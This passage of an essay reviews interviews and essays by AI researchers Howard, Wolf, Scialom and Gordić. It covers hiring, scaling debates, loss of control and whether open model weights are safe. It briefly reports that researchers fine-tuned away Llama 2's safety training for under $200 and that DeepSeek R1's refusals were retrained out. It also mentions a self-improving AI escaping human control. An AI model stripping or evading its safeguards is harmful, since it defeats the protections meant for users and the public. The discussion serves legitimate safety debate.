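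The best reply is that it helps to have many researchers on one topic, because they can share code and compare results, and their small gains multiply. Seven hundred improvements of 0.1% would double a program's speed. Many neglected ideas are also not worth pursuing, and people remember the ones that were. Researchers had a good reason to work more on chatbot-style models, because a single model can do thousands of different jobs. Howard's own lab, Answer.AI, benefits from the incentives he criticises, since it adapts the Llama models that Meta paid to train.

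That reply doesn't refute Howard's narrower claim that a small lab can do valuable work that larger labs leave undone. His career supports it. Le Scao and colleagues list ULMFiT, which Howard wrote with Sebastian Ruder in 2018, among the works that made pretrained language models standard.

### What Answer.AI has produced

The lab's first big release, in March 2024, let people fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on two gaming GPUs with 24 gigabytes of memory each. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the model alone takes up 140 gigabytes. The lab combined two existing methods, QLoRA and FSDP. QLoRA compresses each parameter to four bits, reducing the total to 35 gigabytes, and trains only a small set of added parameters. FSDP then splits the model between the two cards, at about 17.5 gigabytes each. Howard called the job "extremely unpleasant" because it consisted mostly of finding faults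 in poorly documented software. Few academics would probably choose such work for the citations, which supports his argument.

His colleague Benjamin Clavié then decided that the world needed a new BERT and, without asking permission, recruited people who had worked on improved versions. Answer.AI and its partners released the result, ModernBERT, in December 2024. It can read 8,192 tokens at once, compared with BERT's 512, and even its larger version has fewer than 400 million parameters. The lab has also released FastHTML, a tool for building web applications.

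Gordić titled one chapter of the interview "fast.ai future?" In November 2024, after the interview, fast.ai joined Answer.AI, and the two started a course on solving problems with code and AI.

The course also fits the interview's last chapter, "unlocking human potential". Howard told AiLab (2021) that all his work focused on making deep learning more accessible. Metacast's *#15* lists decentralised education and funding "the world's dark talent" among Howard's topics, presumably meaning talented people that universities and employers overlook. He may well have discussed similar topics with Gordić.

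### Getting hired

Howard says that when he sees excellent work that nobody else would have done, he nearly always contacts the person who made it. He estimates that about 80% of these people have an unusual background, such as poverty, illness or leaving school early. He likes to hire such people because those who succeed despite obstacles are often creative and persistent.

Benjamin Warner, one of Howard's early recruits, had no qualifications in mathematics or computer science. Jonathan Whitaker was living in Zimbabwe. Howard didn't know Clavié but read his code and liked it. Kerem Turgutlu had built a leading Turkish language model alone, in his spare time and with no budget. Everyone at the lab interviews each candidate, but by the time of the podcast it had hired all but one, so most of the selection happens before the interviews.

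Howard's method is a little less open than it sounds. Turgutlu had been his best master's student, Warner had stood out in the fast.ai community, and another recruit had run AI at Fidelity and Pfizer. Howard has trouble noticing people who have no time for unpaid projects or whose employers keep their code secret.

Much less is on record about how Wolf hires. Akiki and colleagues mention job opportunities as one reason people volunteered for BigScience. Contributing to open projects is probably a good way to get Hugging Face's attention, but that is an inference, not advice from Wolf.

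Gordić's route into the field was more conventional than those in Howard's stories. He told Bouchard (2023), in *Leaving Deepmind to start his own Startup!*, that he dropped out of a master's because he couldn't bear sitting through general classes. A friend recommended the book *Cracking the Coding Interview*, and he practised algorithms and entered programming competitions. At first almost every company rejected him. Then he heard about a machine-learning summer camp about three days before the deadline. Its organisers worked at Microsoft, which helped him get a job there as a software engineer. He joined the team behind the HoloLens headset, worked on eye tracking and learned machine learning on the side before moving to DeepMind.

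Gordić got in partly by preparing for the standard interviews that Howard thinks would miss Howard's own best recruits. Gordić also had a demanding technical degree, experience at Microsoft and some luck. He recommends that people who want to be engineers take fast.ai's course, then build things and reimplement papers. He tells aspiring research scientists to get a doctorate and become expert in something narrow. A portfolio can replace a machine-learning degree for some jobs, but Gordić doesn't claim that it can for all of them.

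### Choosing what to work on

The interviews seem to contain little about research taste, the ability to choose good problems. No chapter is about it, though Howard's on incentives probably comes closest. On the Latent Space podcast, he suggested looking for methods that once showed promise but nobody followed up properly. He also wants work that wouldn't have happened otherwise and leads to practical results. ModernBERT meets these criteria, but they are more useful for rejecting bad projects than for finding good ones.

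Wolf wrote in his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI Model* that he lacked this ability himself. He recalled that he could predict the exam questions at school but was a mediocre doctoral student, because he found it hard to question what he had learned. With BigScience he started from a supercomputer and asked what it could make possible, which is a sensible way to find a project but requires a resource few people have.

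## What do the interviews say about AGI and safety?

No chapter title in the four interviews mentions AGI, risk or alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend). The closest are "The Sci-Fi moment" and "What happens next?", both from the Scialom interview. Class Central lists the second as the last chapter before the questions and answers.

Without transcripts, chapter titles are the most direct evidence available, but they can't show that a subject never came up. For example, Gordić appeared on the Super Data Science Podcast in April 2024, in an episode titled as a question about what humans will do when machines are vastly more intelligent. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, is not among the six topics in the show notes. But Gordić and his host discuss how it would affect society for about three minutes, in the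 part listed under formal education. Similarly, Latent Space subtitled its 2024 interview with Scialom "The Path to Open Source AGI", but none of the interview's 20 chapter titles mentions AGI.

Scialom was willing to talk about the subject when other hosts raised it. Leiser gave it a chapter of more than four minutes in *Llama 2, Llama 3, Agents & AGI with Thomas Scialom*. Scialom's hour with Gordić included a chapter on the future and a round of questions, so it probably touched on the subject too, but this is a guess. The opinions that follow all come from other conversations and essays.

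### Is scale enough?

In 2018 Scialom told a group of French children that general intelligence was a fantasy. When Krohn reminded him of this on Super Data Science in September 2023, Scialom said his answer depended on his mood and that he was bad at predictions. He now leaned towards thinking that scaling alone could produce AGI, though without "a strong conviction".

Scialom's main evidence was an experiment with the board game Othello. Researchers trained a small model to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. The model learned to choose legal moves almost every time. The researchers could also read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different board, the model's moves changed to match. Scialom took this as a clear sign that predicting the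 next token can lead to real understanding.

But Othello has 64 squares and a few fixed rules, and the researchers could give the model as many games as it needed. The experiment is good evidence that a model can work out what produced its data, but much weaker evidence that a bigger model would do so for medicine or politics, where the data are patchy and nobody knows all the rules. Scialom himself was puzzled that models could reason impressively and then make silly mistakes.

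Gordić made a similar argument with an example he credited to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. In it, a detective novel ends with the words "The killer is", and a model has to predict the name that comes next. The easiest way to get it right is to understand the plot. Gordić didn't know whether scaling up existing methods could be enough for general intelligence, "but it feels like it can".

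Krohn also asked him about an argument from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data as the largest language models. LeCun assumed that a child of that age has been awake for 16,000 hours and receives about 20 megabytes a second through the eyes, or more than a million gigabytes in total. The models' training text came to about 20,000 gigabytes. LeCun concluded that language is only "the icing on the cake" and that most knowledge comes from the physical world.

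Gordić agreed with the premise but drew a more optimistic conclusion. He expected developers to get more computing power and more data of every kind. They were already training models on images and sound, he said, and had hardly begun to use the video on YouTube. He also thought people underrate how much training a baby has had before birth. He compared billions of years of evolution to pretraining, a person's life to fine-tuning, and learning from society what is acceptable to preference training.

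The problem with the analogy is that the human genome is too small to hold anything like the contents of a trained network. Its roughly three billion letters fit into 750 megabytes, while the largest Llama 2 model takes up 140 gigabytes. Evolution may have passed down a very good way of learning instead, in which case models could need a better algorithm rather than more video. Gordić left some room for this, since he expected gains from having a model write out its reasoning, or produce several answers and pick the best. Developers have since relied heavily on both.

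Wolf was more sceptical. In his March 2025 essay *The Einstein AI Model*, he argued that language models resemble excellent students, who answer the questions they are given, while great scientists ask questions that others have missed, often by doubting something everyone believes. His examples include Copernicus and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which grew out of a bacterial defence system that biologists had known about for years before anyone thought to edit genes with it. He was responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had predicted that AI could soon compress a century of scientific progress into a decade. Wolf expected "yes-men on servers" instead, and wanted tests that reward a model for challenging its own training data.

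The essay predates the mathematical results of 2026, so it can't be taken as Wolf's current opinion. That year, AI systems solved many long-standing open problems, including some of the most famous in mathematics, which a yes-man would not have done. Wolf could fairly reply that people had posed those problems, often decades earlier, and that choosing a good new question is a different skill. But an old problem often stays open because everyone approaches it in the same wrong way, so solving it can require much of the originality he thought was missing. The results don't refute his narrower claim about choosing questions, which is harder to test.

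### Who would be in control?

On the Super Data Science Podcast, Gordić gave no date for superintelligence, saying only that "we are getting there." His most definite forecast was that some of the huge models of 2024 would run on very small devices within five years.

He was unsure what superintelligence would mean for people. One hopeful precedent is that people kept playing chess and Go after programs overtook them, and even learned new moves from the programs. But a chess program is better than people at only one thing. With AI that is better at everything, he said, "all bets are off" about how society would look and where people would find purpose.

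He also discussed loss of control, although only briefly. LeCun had argued that less intelligent people often control more intelligent ones, as when a chief executive manages cleverer employees. Gordić thought this missed the size of the difference. An employee may be some IQ points ahead of the boss, whereas an AI that can improve itself could end up as far ahead of people as people are ahead of cats. (Krohn objected that cats do control people, so Gordić switched to pigeons.)

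He didn't elaborate or suggest how to keep such a system under control. About 40 minutes earlier, he had said "we need to accelerate", arguing that new technology is the best hope of curing cancer and supplying clean energy. He added that he didn't subscribe to a "dogma", apparently meaning e/acc, an online movement that favours developing AI as fast as possible.

These two opinions are hard to reconcile. Gordić argues for speed as if AI were a tool that people direct, but his comparison of people to pigeons implies that they couldn't direct it. He could have made his position consistent by saying either that the danger is remote or that researchers will learn to control AI as they build it. He said neither, and Krohn, a self-described techno-optimist, didn't press him.

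Scialom worried about a more immediate risk, that of models connected to outside tools. Before Llama 2 he had worked on Toolformer, a model that learned when to call on programs such as a calculator or a search engine. Krohn pointed out that some people thought AGI would be harmless because nobody would connect it to the world, but projects like Toolformer were making that connection. Scialom agreed that the risks were of a different order from those of a model confined to a chat window, since a model with tools can act on bad advice itself rather than just give it to someone.

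Howard worries that too few people will understand AI. In *How To Solve It With Code*, he says he and Rachel Thomas started fast.ai because they thought AI was likely to be the most significant technology for hundreds of years. They thought it could go "really badly", with more inequality and lost opportunities, if only a few people took part.

Gordić and Howard therefore have nearly opposite fears. If the main danger is an uncontrollable AI, more people building powerful systems means more chances for one to escape control. But wider access is a protection if the main danger is a small group controlling AI and using it against everyone else.

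### Is it safe to release a model's weights?

Scialom said on Super Data Science that a company should set a higher safety standard for an open model than for a closed one. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen the questions and answers and cut off users who abuse it. Once it has published the weights, anyone can retrain the model to do what they like. He praised OpenAI and Anthropic for their safety work, which his team had borrowed from. He thought language models were not yet dangerous enough to keep closed. He preferred to make Llama 2 too cautious at first and relax later versions if the caution proved unnecessary.

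But the higher standard was difficult to enforce. A few months after the release, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter chat model on a single GPU for less than $200. Many users didn't need to do this, because Meta had also published the pretrained versions, which had no safety training to remove. Meta's safety reward model and its attempts to provoke harmful answers made the chat models less likely to give ordinary users such answers, but did little to stop someone who wanted them and knew how to fine-tune a model.

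Scialom still wanted AGI to be open eventually, once there was regulation, because he didn't want a few people to control it. He said an open AGI would be better than a closed one "historically speaking", but didn't say which history he meant. Open-source software has a good record, but its maintainers can fix a flaw and ask everyone to update, whereas people who want to misuse a model will keep the old version. Meta itself has become more hesitant. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that the company would need to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

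The best argument against releasing the most capable models is that nobody can take a release back. If a company releases a model's weights and then discovers that the model can help someone make a biological weapon, it can do nothing about the copies, whereas waiting six months and finding the model harmless only delays the release. Waiting is worthwhile even when the danger is fairly unlikely, provided the possible harm is large enough.

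Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows that the worry is no longer hypothetical. The company could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It therefore added programs that screen conversations for this kind of help, along with stronger protection against theft of the weights. A downloadable model has neither protection. If the best open models are only about three months behind the best public closed ones, as Raschka estimates, models of similar general ability soon become available without them. (A gap in general ability may not match the gap in dangerous knowledge, which could be wider or narrower.)

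Wolf would probably ask to see the tests behind a claim that a model is too dangerous to release. In January 2025 he criticised an essay by Amodei that called for stricter controls on chip exports to China and played down the achievement of DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that publishes its models' weights. According to *Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face on Dario's "On DeepSeek and Export Controls"*, he objected that Amodei's comparisons with closed models relied on internal evaluations that Anthropic had not published. That dispute was about ability rather than danger, but safety claims are also hard to check when the tests are unpublished. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release also makes money by keeping it closed, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason matters more. An interview with Delangue in Turing Post raises the same suspicion that safety can be a cover for business interests,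 though Hugging Face has a business interest in open models.

Howard set out the case for openness in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, published in July 2023, the same month as Llama 2. He was responding to proposals that governments license the development of powerful models. He argued that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, can't ensure that nobody will ever use it for harm. In his view, the only way to be sure is to keep the full model from the public, which gives its owners a power that everyone else lacks. The more powerful AI turns out to be, the worse that imbalance becomes, and other people will have a strong reason to steal the model or seize control of the company. Howard wanted governments to regulate harmful uses rather than development, and to let as many people as possible work on defences.

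The strongest part of this argument starts from the other side's premise that AI could overpower whole societies. Someone who believes that should be very worried about handing it to two or three companies. The argument is weaker on defence, because some attacks are much easier to carry out than to stop. A thousand people with the same biology model can't develop and distribute a vaccine as fast as one of them can spread a disease. Rules about use also come too late if a single use is catastrophic.

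DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, provides evidence for Howard's side. The model refused or evaded questions that are politically sensitive in China, such as those about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Within a month, the search company Perplexity had retrained it to answer them and published the new weights as R1 1776. Users of a closed model could not have removed the same restrictions themselves. But the episode also supports the other side, because much the same techniques could be used to retrain a model to explain how to commit a massacre.

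One partial solution is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text relevant to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models were otherwise about as capable as before, and they resisted relearning the knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. But they could still use the information if it was in the prompt, so a model with a search engine would regain some of the removed knowledge.

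Filtering training data is even less promising as a defense against hacking. A model that can find and fix a fault in a program has most of the knowledge needed to exploit one, and no developer will remove programming from the training data. The Turing Post interview describes the cybersecurity argument as more complicated than "closed is safer", which seems right. With an open model, a hospital or a small software project can check its own code without paying a large company or showing it anything confidential. An attacker can run the same model on the same code, so it matters who looks first and how quickly the defender can install a fix.
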